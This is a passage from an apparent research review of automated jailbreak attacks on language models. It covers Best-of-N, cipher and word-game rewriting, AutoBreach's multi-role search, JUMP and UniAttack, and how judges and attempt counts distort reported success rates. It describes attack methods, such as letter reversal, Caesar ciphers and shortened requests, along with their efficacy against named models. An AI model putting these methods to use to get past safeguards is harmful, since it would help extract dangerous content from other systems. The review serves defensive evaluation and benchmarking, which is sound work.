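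Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on 159 requests from HarmBench, and people checked the apparent successes. With up to 10,000 randomly changed versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending Claude each request once, unchanged, had worked on 0.6%. Similar random changes to images and recorded speech also worked.

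Most of the successes took far fewer versions. With a limit of 100 versions, the success rate was 50% on GPT-4o and 41% on Claude. The GPT-4o run cost $9. With 500 attempts per request, randomly altered versions succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as the same request repeated unchanged.

Best-of-N replaces handwork with a large number of queries, and its successful prompts worked mostly by chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent one again, it produced another harmful answer only about 20% of the time. An attacker therefore can't reuse one garbled prompt as they would a good cipher, and has to start again for each request. If an attacker makes 100 requests to Claude and tries up to 100 versions of each, 41 succeed. The 59 that fail use 5,900 queries, so the attacker needs more than 140 queries per success. The Zulu rule needed about two on GPT-4 in 2023.

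Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) rose with the number of versions *N* in a way that fitted another power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b}$$

They could predict the success rate on text at 10,000 versions from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A curve through the two Claude figures, 41% at 100 versions and 78% at 10,000, would reach 90% at about 220,000 versions per request. But that extrapolation may be wrong, because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success on open models does not follow a clean power law.

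Attackers can also combine repetition with a reusable prompt. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding many-shot examples cut the number of versions needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. The cost falls less sharply, because each of the 274 prompts includes the long list of examples.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, show why defenders should test for such combinations. With 100 attempts per request, the original Best-of-N succeeded on 62% to 92% of requests to three small open models. When the models first had to assess whether each request was harmful, Best-of-N succeeded on at most 3%. Against the same defence, a published rewriting rule had a success rate below 5% when used once, but when repeated 100 times it succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests to the three models. Fewer of those answers contained specific, usable detail (24%, 8% and 1%).

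### Do stronger models become more exposed?

GPT-4's results with ciphers suggest that better models are easier to attack this way. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern in very small tests. When taught ciphers in the prompt, older or smaller models produced only gibberish, but some newer ones gave harmful answers.

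*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that reasoning helps models resist simple jailbreaks but makes them more vulnerable to attacks that layer several ciphers.

Stronger models also give better answers once an attack has worked. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless biology questions. They measured the share of its normal accuracy that each model lost:

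$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Losses are relative to a model's normal score, so a model that normally gets 80 questions right and gets 60 right in cipher has lost 25%. Across all the jailbreaks, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1%, and the much stronger Opus 4.6, with the maximum time to think, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference is explained by how well the models decode. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded more accurately also answered more accurately. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on those that needed only recall.

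This experiment measured the quality of the answers, not how often the models refused. Zhu and colleagues note that most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. A stronger model can therefore do more damage if a cipher works, but its developer may also have made the cipher less likely to work.

### How well old rules survive

Developers can block a known rule quickly. Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer 34% of requests encoded in Base64. Yong and colleagues later tried Base64 on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and succeeded with only one of 520 requests, and they suggest that OpenAI may have added safeguards against it. Translating the same requests into Zulu still worked for more than half of them, so any such safeguards did not cover every rule.

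By 2026, a much wider range of published rules had largely stopped working on strong commercial models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied six fixed transformations to 7,826 harmful requests, making 46,956 attempts on each of two Claude models. The transformations, which included Base64, character ciphers and a DAN-style persona, succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if every success was on a different request, they worked on only about 1% of the requests to Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% for TAP.

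Franco's results support Chen and colleagues' criticism that a fixed, handmade rule is easy to counter. They provide less evidence about unpublished codes, the kind that bijection learning generates and that AutoBreach is designed to invent automatically.

A filter could look for signs of encoding in general instead of looking for particular codes. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters in each token. A common English word is often a single token, but the same word in a Caesar cipher breaks into several short ones. The measure doesn't depend on which cipher is used, so it could also detect a new one. But text in a language with little training data tends to break up in the same way, so a strict filter might block harmless prompts in Zulu.

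## The AutoBreach experiment and its comparison with earlier methods

A fixed cipher can work for many requests until the developer blocks it, and then someone has to invent another. Chen and colleagues designed AutoBreach to invent such rules automatically. It succeeded on an average of 82% of requests across seven targets when it could search for a new rule for each one, and on about 38% across six of those targets when it had to reuse one rule. AutoBreach outperformed the other methods in both tests, but the size of its lead depends on which attacker model each method used and whether calls to helper models are counted.

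### How AutoBreach finds a rule

AutoBreach divides the work among four roles, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for all of them:

1. The attacker proposes a rewriting rule. Its instructions include several rules that people had already found to work.
2. The supervisor rates the rule from 1 to 10 before the target sees anything. If the rating is below 10, the attacker tries again.
3. The mapper shortens the request to a brief phrase and applies the rule to it.
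4. The evaluator scores the target's answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search, and after anything lower the attacker proposes another rule.

Suppose again that a model refuses to give soup recipes, and the attacker proposes spelling words backwards. The mapper might shorten "Please explain how I can make leek soup at home" to "leek soup" and turn that into "puos keel". Chen and colleagues added the shortening step because the mapper made mistakes when it encoded whole sentences. Target models also misread unfamiliar rules, so each rule comes with a worked example.

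The supervisor resembles the pruning step in TAP, except that the attacker keeps improving a rule until the supervisor gives it full marks.

### Results with a new rule for each request

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment between 10 and 20 April 2024 on the 50-request version of AdvBench. They allowed each method up to 30 queries per request, except GCG, for which they copied published results.

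| Target | PAIR | TAP | GPTFuzzer | AutoBreach | AutoBreach queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 96% | 94% | 10.20 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12% | 8% | 58% | 62% | 12.56 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4% | 24% | 76% | 96% | 7.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 82% | 70% | 90% | 8.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 80% | 62% | 90% | 2.93 |
| Bing Chat website | 34% | 60% | 48% | 68% | – |
| GPT-4 website | 32% | 62% | 54% | 76% | – |
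| Average | 41% | 59% | 66% | 82% | 8.4 |

On the five targets with query counts, GPTFuzzer averaged 15.1 queries, TAP 20.0 and PAIR 21.8. These three methods and AutoBreach all did worse on the GPT-4 website than on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. The two tests also used different versions of the service, so Chen and colleagues can only suggest that websites have stronger defences.

The 2025 version of the paper adds tests on two larger collections of requests. On the same five models, AutoBreach's average success rate was 84% on 400 requests from HarmBench and 80% on 100 from JailbreakBench, compared with 86% on the 50 AdvBench requests in the first test. Its success therefore did not depend on those particular 50 requests.

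AutoBreach's lead also looks smaller in the new version. Chen and colleagues added five more rival methods, and the best of them, IRIS, averaged 82% on those five models. Another, FuzzLLM, beat AutoBreach on Llama-2 by 68% to 62%. The paper gives no query counts for these rivals, so AutoBreach may still need far fewer queries.

Reasoning models were harder to jailbreak. Prompts that AutoBreach had found against GPT-4 worked on 36% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, while GPTFuzzer succeeded on 16%, TAP on 12% and PAIR on 8%. Summaries of o1-preview's reasoning showed it identifying harmful requests and declining them. Including this model would lower AutoBreach's average from 82% to 76.5%.

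### What each part contributes

To find out which parts of AutoBreach matter, Chen and colleagues started with a basic version and added the parts one at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The basic version succeeded on 52% of requests with an average of 14.56 queries. Adding the supervisor raised success to 68% and cut the average to 8.38 queries. Success then rose to 74% with a separate mapper, 82% with a shortened request, and 90% with worked examples. By then the average had fallen to 2.93 queries.

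Together, the additions clearly helped, raising successes from 26 requests to 45. The contribution of each part is less certain. The mapper, for example, added only three successes, which could be chance. Each part's measured gain also depends on the order in which the parts were added, so shortening requests might have helped more or less without a separate mapper.

AutoBreach's average of 2.93 queries either leaves out failed searches or includes some that stopped before the 30-query limit. Five of the 50 searches failed. If each had used 30 queries, the average would be at least 3.9, even if every other search had succeeded on its first query. If the average covers only successes and each failure used 30 queries, AutoBreach needed about 6.3 queries per jailbreak. The same calculation gives about 26 for TAP, so AutoBreach still needed far fewer.

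### One rule for every request

For the reuse test, Chen and colleagues took the rule or prompt that had needed the fewest queries on each target and tried it on the whole list of 50 requests. They left out the GPT-4 website. These are the average success rates on the other six targets:

| Method | New search for each request | One reused attack | Range when reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBreach | 83% | 38% | 18–52% |
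| CipherChat | – | 17% | 12–30% |
| DeepInception | – | 14% | 8–28% |
| TAP | 58% | 12% | 4–20% |
| PAIR | 43% | 6% | 2–12% |

AutoBreach kept almost half of its success when it reused a rule, while TAP kept about a fifth and PAIR about a seventh. This is an advantage, though TAP and PAIR were not designed to produce reusable prompts.

The rules are still far from universal by the paper's Definition 1, which requires a rule to work on every request. The broadest rule, on Claude 3 Sonnet, failed on 24 of the 50 requests, and the narrowest, on Llama-2, failed on 41. More than half of AutoBreach's success therefore came from searching again.

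This test may underestimate how broad AutoBreach's rules can be. A rule that succeeds on its first query may have met an easy request, and on GPT-4 Turbo many rules probably tied for the fewest queries. A better way to find a broad rule would be to try several on a few requests and keep the best. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they optimised one GCG suffix on 25 requests together. GCG is missing from the reuse test, although it has the strongest published evidence of reuse on an open model.

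The comparison with CipherChat also depends on the attacker's access, because Chen and colleagues ran CipherChat without its usual system prompt. That is a fair test of an attack through a public website, but a programmer using an API might get better results. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested the templates from CipherChat's original implementation on five newer models. At least one of the five templates worked on an average of 88.5% of HarmBench requests. This figure is not comparable with the 17% for one template, but it suggests that the reuse test understates how well CipherChat can work.

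AutoBreach's lead was smaller when Chen and colleagues moved attacks from one model to another. They picked 20 successful attacks at random from each method on each of two source models and tried them up to ten times on other targets. Averaged over all ten pairs of source and target, AutoBreach succeeded 38% of the time, TAP 33% and PAIR 30.5%. With only 20 attacks per pair, each attack accounts for five percentage points of a pair's success rate. AutoBreach had some success on Llama-2, where no TAP or PAIR attack worked.

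### Calls that the query count leaves out

AutoBreach saves queries to the target partly by sending more to its helpers. Suppose a search succeeds on its third query and the supervisor approves the first rule. Under the published procedure, the attacker, mapper and evaluator each run three times and the supervisor runs once, for a total of ten helper calls and three target queries. Each rule the supervisor rejects adds at least two more helper calls.

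Chen and colleagues report running times but not the number of helper calls. AutoBreach took an average of seven to eight hours to process the 50 requests, or about nine minutes each. A commercial target usually answered within about ten seconds, so even a dozen queries would take only about two minutes. Helper calls probably took up much of the remaining time.

The attacker has to pay for these calls too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 Turbo in every role may be expensive, though they do not give a price.

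A study by He and colleagues shows how much this can affect a comparison. They gave 11 attacks the same limits on calls to the target and counted calls to the attacker model separately. They did not test AutoBreach, but they did test ReNeLLM, which has a similar checking step that may call the attacker model several times before anything reaches the target. ReNeLLM needed the fewest target calls among the automated methods, 3.9 per request on average, but many attacker calls. PAIR needed more target calls but far fewer attacker calls. None of the methods driven by an attacker model was efficient in both target calls and attacker calls.

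*Break Me If You Can* (2026) counts both kinds of call together and reports 26.4 calls per successful jailbreak for TAP and 35.3 for PAIR. But some calls can be much longer than others. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), PAIR used far more tokens per query than ReNeLLM. A fair estimate of AutoBreach's cost would therefore need both the number and the length of its helper calls.

AutoBreach sends few queries to the target model. That count is the right measure for an attacker who mainly worries about losing an account, but it leaves out most of the work that an attacker on a budget has to pay for.

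The limit of 30 queries could also affect the ranking, because a low limit favours methods that succeed early, as AutoBreach does. PAIR normally makes up to 90 attempts. When He and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, TAP beat Best-of-N with five calls to the target model (60.5% to 43.5%) but lost with 100 (91.5% to 96.0%).

### Different attacker models

AutoBreach used GPT-4 Turbo as its attacker, while PAIR and TAP used Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. Chen and colleagues kept Vicuna for those two methods because they did worse with GPT-4 Turbo, which often refused to help once it saw the harmful request. The paper's appendix gives results for both attackers:

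| Method and attacker | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBreach, GPT-4 Turbo | 94% | 62% | 96% | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| TAP, GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 0% | 4% | 40% | 52% | 33% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 Turbo | 64% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 32% | 26% |
| AutoBreach, Vicuna | 52% | 6% | 48% | 68% | 60% | 47% |
| TAP, Vicuna | 94% | 8% | 24% | 82% | 80% | 58% |
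| PAIR, Vicuna | 98% | 12% | 4% | 58% | 50% | 44% |

When every method uses Vicuna as the attacker, TAP beats AutoBreach on four of the five targets. AutoBreach's lead in the main experiment therefore depends on a strong attacker model. Chen and colleagues suggest that Vicuna is not good enough at working out word games to write precise rules.

AutoBreach deserves some credit for this, because it can use a strong commercial model as its attacker when that model refuses to play the same role in rival methods. Chen and colleagues think that shortening the request makes it look less harmful to the attacker model. Someone who has removed the safety training from a strong open model, as Panfilov and colleagues did, would not need this advantage. The experiment does not show whether AutoBreach would beat TAP if both used an equally capable attacker model that never refused.

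### Human graders and shortened requests

Chen and colleagues also asked volunteers to judge whether the answers were harmful and matched the original request, and success rates generally fell. AutoBreach's best result was 72%, on GPT-3.5, where the automatic judge had put it at 90%. It still did better than the other methods, so human grading mainly lowers the estimate of how often AutoBreach works.

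Shortening the request may explain some of the drop. The evaluator's instructions contain the shortened phrase, whereas those for PAIR and TAP contain the full goal. For example, if someone asks for a review that will put people off leek soup and the mapper reduces this to "leek soup", the target may answer with a recipe and the evaluator may give it full marks. A volunteer who read the original request would mark the recipe as a failure.

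Chen and colleagues used another model to check whether shortening preserved the meaning of each request. The average similarity between the requests and their shortened forms was 0.88, above the threshold of 0.8 that they took from earlier work. But the average can be high even if some requests changed a great deal, and a phrase can be close in meaning to a request without stating what the user wants done.

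### Known rules and new defences

Most of AutoBreach's 45 successes on GPT-4 Turbo came from simple, familiar rules. Letter reversal accounted for 21 and the Caesar cipher, which CipherChat had already used, for 12. More elaborate rules, such as splitting and shuffling letters, succeeded less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo understands simple rules better.

People supplied the starting rules and wrote the instructions for all four roles, which weakens the claim that AutoBreach removes the need for handwork. After that, the program ran without help, so the human effort per jailbreak was small. But the experiment gives only limited evidence that AutoBreach can find good rules that differ from those people already know. A developer who blocked reversal and the Caesar cipher would have stopped 33 of the 45 successful attacks, and the program would have had to find replacements.

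The published paper includes a partial test of AutoBreach against defences. Chen and colleagues added one defence at a time to the same five models and ran AutoBreach again. Without a defence, it averaged 86% success and 8.4 queries. A line in the system prompt forbidding word games lowered success to 76% and raised the average to 14.2 queries. Paraphrasing the prompt before it reached the target model had a slightly larger effect, with 72% success and 15.7 queries.

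AutoBreach therefore adapted to these defences without a person rewriting its instructions, although it needed more than ten queries, the paper's limit for high efficiency. This is stronger evidence of adaptability than Definition 2 requires. But an extra line in a system prompt is a weak defence, and the experiment did not test AutoBreach against a model retrained to refuse encoded requests or a classifier trained to recognise them.

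The criticism of handwork is less prominent in the published 2025 version. The abstract of the 2024 preprint lists "a reliance on manual crafting" among the faults of earlier attacks. Chen and colleagues replaced this with "validity" in the published abstract, but the body of the paper still criticises handmade rules and defines adaptability.

### JUMP: a shared set of prompts

Hsu and colleagues made similar criticisms in February 2025. They objected that most attacks optimise a prompt for one request at a time, which takes too long when there are many requests, and that handwritten prompts take too much human effort. Their method, JUMP, searches for a set of templates that many requests can share.

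The search tries to find the set *Q* that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \min_{q \in Q} \mathcal{L}(x,q,y)$$

where *x* is a request, *y* is an agreeable opening and $\mathcal{L}$ is the same kind of loss that GCG uses. For each request, only the best template in the set counts. One template can therefore suit recipes while another suits shopping lists, and neither has to work on everything.

The program starts with 50 templates and gives each a batch of 20 requests. In each round, an attacker model suggests dozens of extensions to a template, and the program keeps the extension with the lowest average loss on that batch. A single prompt optimised for all requests worked on only 6.7% of unseen requests to Llama-2-7B and 1.0% to Llama-3-8B, which may be why Hsu and colleagues switched to a set of prompts.

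They report their best results with JUMP++, which starts from handwritten templates. These are its success rates on unseen AdvBench requests, as judged by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta:

| Target | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 56.7% | 96.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.5% | 50.0% |

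Even for a single attempt, the program first calculates the loss for every template on the target and puts the most promising ones first. This requires access to the target's probabilities, so the figures do not measure how well a template would work for someone who chose it without that information.

Building the set can also take a long time. Hsu and colleagues allowed each search 150,000 seconds, or almost 42 hours. In a separate experiment on defences, they gave AutoDAN 300 seconds for each request. If both methods used all their time, the shared set would start to save time only after 500 requests. They do not compare the number of queries or the cost.

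Against closed models, JUMP++ has to rely on transfer, and its success depends heavily on the handwritten templates it starts from. Attacks developed on Llama-3 worked on 62.9% of requests to GPT-4o on the first attempt when the search started from AutoDAN's templates. With the templates Hsu and colleagues wrote, the figure was 2.9%. AutoDAN also scored 2.9% with its own templates, so the higher success rate required both JUMP++'s search and AutoDAN's templates.

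JUMP comes closer than AutoBreach to avoiding a separate search for each request, but no version of it meets all the goals that Hsu and colleagues set. In their comparison, they mark the basic version as unreadable, the readable version as inefficient and JUMP++ as dependent on handwritten prompts. They also list the last two problems as limitations of the method.

### UniAttack: combining existing attacks

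Two years after AutoBreach, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated all three criticisms in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*. They argue that most black-box attacks target a narrow set of defences, depend on fixed handmade templates that people must redesign after a model update, and often need many queries. Their method, UniAttack, combines parts of existing attacks into reusable templates.

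AutoBreach starts with at least three published attacks that work in different ways. A helper model condenses each attack into a single sentence, and the program keeps the sentence only if it retains at least half the original attack's success rate. The helper then combines the remaining sentences into a template and rewrites the template until it beats every attack that contributed to it. If five rounds of rewriting are not enough, the program starts again with different examples.

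In the final test, Wang and colleagues inserted each of the 520 AdvBench instructions into a template and sent each resulting prompt once. UniAttack succeeded on 87% of requests on average across eight commercial models. Its success rate was 99% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 98% on GPT-4.1 Nano, but only 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the best of the four rival methods reached 2%.

Because each request gets one attempt, these figures are better evidence of universality than AutoBreach's 82%. UniAttack doesn't need a new search when the request changes. But AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, and the template library may contain several templates for each target, so the results don't show how broadly any one template works.

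The claims about efficiency are much weaker. Wang and colleagues report between 1.01 and 2.81 calls per successful attack. With one attempt per request, this number is 1 divided by the success rate, so a rate of 35.57% gives 2.81. It excludes all the calls used to condense attacks, test the sentences and improve the templates.

The paper also reports that UniAttack used between 0.03% and 4.96% as many tokens per success as the other methods. Multiplying the token figures by the success rates gives almost exactly 250 tokens per attempt on both DeepSeek models, 390 on both OpenAI models, 350 on both Gemini models and 500 on both Claude models. Measured totals are unlikely to be so even, so these look like fixed estimates for each developer. They also appear to exclude the tokens used to build the templates. Those tokens would add little to each attempt if an attacker used a template thousands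 of times, but the paper does not say how many uses it would take.

PAIR, one of the comparison methods, also seems to have performed unusually badly. It succeeded on only 29% of requests to a version of Llama-3 with its refusals removed, although such a model should answer most harmful requests without a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompt for 20 rounds and then scored only the final version, whereas PAIR normally stops as soon as any version succeeds. That could explain part of the low score, and it makes UniAttack's lead over PAIR hard to interpret.

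UniAttack only partly meets its own standard of avoiding handwork. Wang and colleagues say that template generation needs no manual intervention, but they selected the published attacks it starts from, and the helper model learns from templates that people wrote. Automation still matters, because success on GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 98% to 13% when they used a fixed set of attack sentences instead of extracting new ones.

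No experiment tested adaptability by updating a model and measuring how much of its success UniAttack could recover. The closest one added several layers of defence to the version of Llama-3 without refusals. UniAttack's success fell from 98% to 60%, while that of the best rival, LLM-Fuzzer, fell from almost 100% to 42%. This shows that combined attacks can succeed against defences that stop simpler ones. It doesn't show how quickly the program could replace a template after a developer had trained a model to refuse it.

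## Can success rates from different studies be compared?

All three criticisms of earlier jailbreaks rely on success rates, which researchers use to judge how many requests an attack covers, how many queries it needs per success and how well it works without human help. But the same attack on the same model can have very different success rates in different studies.

Several groups have rerun GCG and PAIR, and their results show how much success rates can differ between studies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) each introduced a standard test for jailbreaks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared five attacks, first without and then with a limit on how unnatural a prompt could look. The figures below are for attacks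 without this limit, with a separate GCG search for each request.

| Study | GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat | PAIR on Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 56% | 88% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 32% | – |
| Chao and colleagues (JailbreakBench) | 3% | 69% |
| Boreiko and colleagues | 36% | 19% |

Taken alone, the JailbreakBench results suggest that PAIR remained effective and GCG did not, but Boreiko's results suggest the opposite. The studies used different requests and judges. Boreiko and colleagues also gave every model Llama-2's cautious system prompt, which probably explains part of PAIR's low score on Vicuna.

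### One answer, different verdicts

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse soup recipes, and a jailbreak gets this reply to a request for leek soup: "Ahoy! Find some leeks, cook them well and season to taste."

Suppose a model answers a jailbreak prompt but gives no quantities or times, so a cook would call the reply useless. The simplest judge looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", finds none and records a success. HarmBench's classifier, a language model trained for grading, would probably also record a success, because it looks for a clear attempt at the task, even an incompetent one. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's willingness from its ability.

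Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote a rubric that allows for partial success. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

If the pirate's recipe gets 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing, these ratings convert to 0.25 and 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.375. The reverse mistake can also occur when a reply begins "I'm sorry, I can't share recipes" but then gives a full, usable recipe, because the reply still fails the phrase test.

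Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Phrase matching overestimated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to place higher the attacks that people ranked lower. The HarmBench classifier and two versions of the StrongREJECT judge had almost no average bias, and their rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 with the human one. Zou and colleagues judged GCG by matching refusal phrases, so their success rates are probably too high.

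Human grading does not by itself make success rates comparable, because the labels depend on what graders are told to look for and how much of each answer they read. Yong and colleagues used human graders and reported a 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, they found the answers generally empty or incoherent. The volunteers who graded AutoBreach were stricter than its automatic judge.

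### Three shared benchmarks

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine incompatible set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. One overlooked difference was the number of tokens the target model was allowed to write, which could change the success rate by up to 30% when measured by phrase matching. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and tested 18 attacks on 33 models with 510 requests. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Models of different sizes within a family were about equally vulnerable, but families differed widely, so an attack's average success rate depends heavily on which families the researchers include.

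JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new, and 100 harmless ones on the same topics to reveal defences that refuse too much. Chao and colleagues also published the attack prompts so that others could check a score without repeating the search. But their default answer length is 150 tokens, so even the two standard tests differ on the setting that Mazeika and colleagues had singled out.

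On the leaderboard, a popular handwritten template succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The best attack also used a handwritten template, but placed a suffix inside it and improved the suffix by random search. It succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-2 with an average of 25 queries. That average excludes the queries used to prepare the template and the starting suffix, and the leaderboard gives no query count for ready-made templates.

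StrongREJECT provides 313 requests specific enough to grade and a scoring rubric. Souly and colleagues ran 37 attacks on three models. On GPT-4o, only two attacks had an average score above 0.5. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have scored 0.95, so the low scores for individual attacks did not mean the model was safe.

The benchmarks also differ on which judge to trust. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 answers. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers themselves and tested some of the same judges.

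| Judge | Agreement in JailbreakBench | Agreement in Boreiko's test |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 92% |
| Llama-3-70B with JailbreakBench's instructions | 90.7% | 84% |

A third of the JailbreakBench sample consisted of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged many of these. In Boreiko's sample, Llama-3-70B missed 42% of the real successes. Each judge did well on one mixture of answers and worse on another, so its published accuracy may not hold for a new attack.

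### Judges under attack

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found larger errors when it compared four judges on 596 answers that people had labelled for HarmBench. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. Three general language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. If 50 of 100 answers were harmful and these rates carried over, the classifier would report about 58 successes and the least sensitive language model only three or four.

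Gao also added harmless framing around harmful answers without changing the harmful text. This reversed the language models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. Adding only a refusal sentence at the start reversed them in 39% to 88% of cases. An attack that makes the target apologise before answering could therefore look much weaker than it is.

Judges can also make an attack look stronger by marking harmless answers as harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, and agreed that 1,437 of them (22%) were. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round, but the counts fit its description of the ratings.) Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these answers, were right only slightly more often than chance. The test was hard because it left out the plain refusals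 that most judges recognise, but published success rates are calculated from the answers that judges flag as harmful.

False alarms matter much more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% in 100 attempts, and in 10,000 attempts a false alarm is almost certain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from such mistakes. Hughes and colleagues had people check Best-of-N's apparent successes, so their figures should be less affected.

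One remedy is to multiply the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 50% becomes 40%. This removes false alarms but does not add back successes that the judge missed, which in Gao's test could be most of the successes.

The error rates also have to be similar for everything being compared. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

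$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that attackers really jailbreak half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if it catches 76% of successes and flags 16% of failures on one model, but catches 90% and flags 30% on the other. A 14-point gap in safety appears where none exists.

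Researchers can reduce the problem by checking the judge on the attacks and models they use. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which introduces an attack spread over many messages, did this with 300 conversations from eight pairings of attacker and target, labelled by two doctoral students. Three candidate judges scored 86%, 66% and 62% on F1, which combines precision with the share of successes caught. These scores are enough to choose between the judges, but an average over all eight pairings could still hide differences between targets.

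### One attempt, 30 attempts or thousands

Even with a perfect judge, success rates would be hard to compare between studies that allow different numbers of attempts, because more attempts raise the same attack's success rate. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, for example, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is about 79% ($1-0.95^{30}$).

But a reader can't reliably convert one rate into another. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt and the other half have no chance. The success rate after one attempt is still 5%, but after 30 it is only 48%, because half of the requests never succeed.

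Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of effect on Llama-2 when they varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

They attribute the gap in one published comparison to unequal numbers of attempts. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (not the group behind bijection learning) reported 89% success for a method that varies such settings and 31% for GCG. The first method chose the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one answer from its final suffix. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the suffixes that GCG produced during its search.

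Repeating a request unaltered can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Another published comparison, by Chu and colleagues, tested 17 jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and allowed each about 50 attempts per request. The best scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The unaltered request got only one attempt and scored 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 50 times at a high temperature, the score was 83%. The two groups used different judges, so the five-point gap between repetition and the best jailbreak means little, but a new method should clearly beat repetition before anyone credits its design.

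Even the 31% is suspiciously high for a cautious model. Many of Chu's requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Boreiko and colleagues wanted to compare attacks that differ in both cost and readability. They counted the arithmetic operations each attack needed and set a limit on unnatural text. The limit uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, counted in a collection of about a trillion tokens. For eight tokens $w_1$ to $w_8$, the perplexity is

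$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{C(w_{n-1})}{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}\right)^{1/7}$$

where *C* is the number of times a token or pair occurs, with a small adjustment for pairs that never do. If each token followed the one before it one time in 100, the result would be 100. The cut-off was 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

The paper then adapted every attack to stay under the limit and tested the original and adapted versions on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests. PRS, which also did best in JailbreakBench, runs a random search inside a handwritten template. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time.

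| Attack | Average success without the limit | Average success within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
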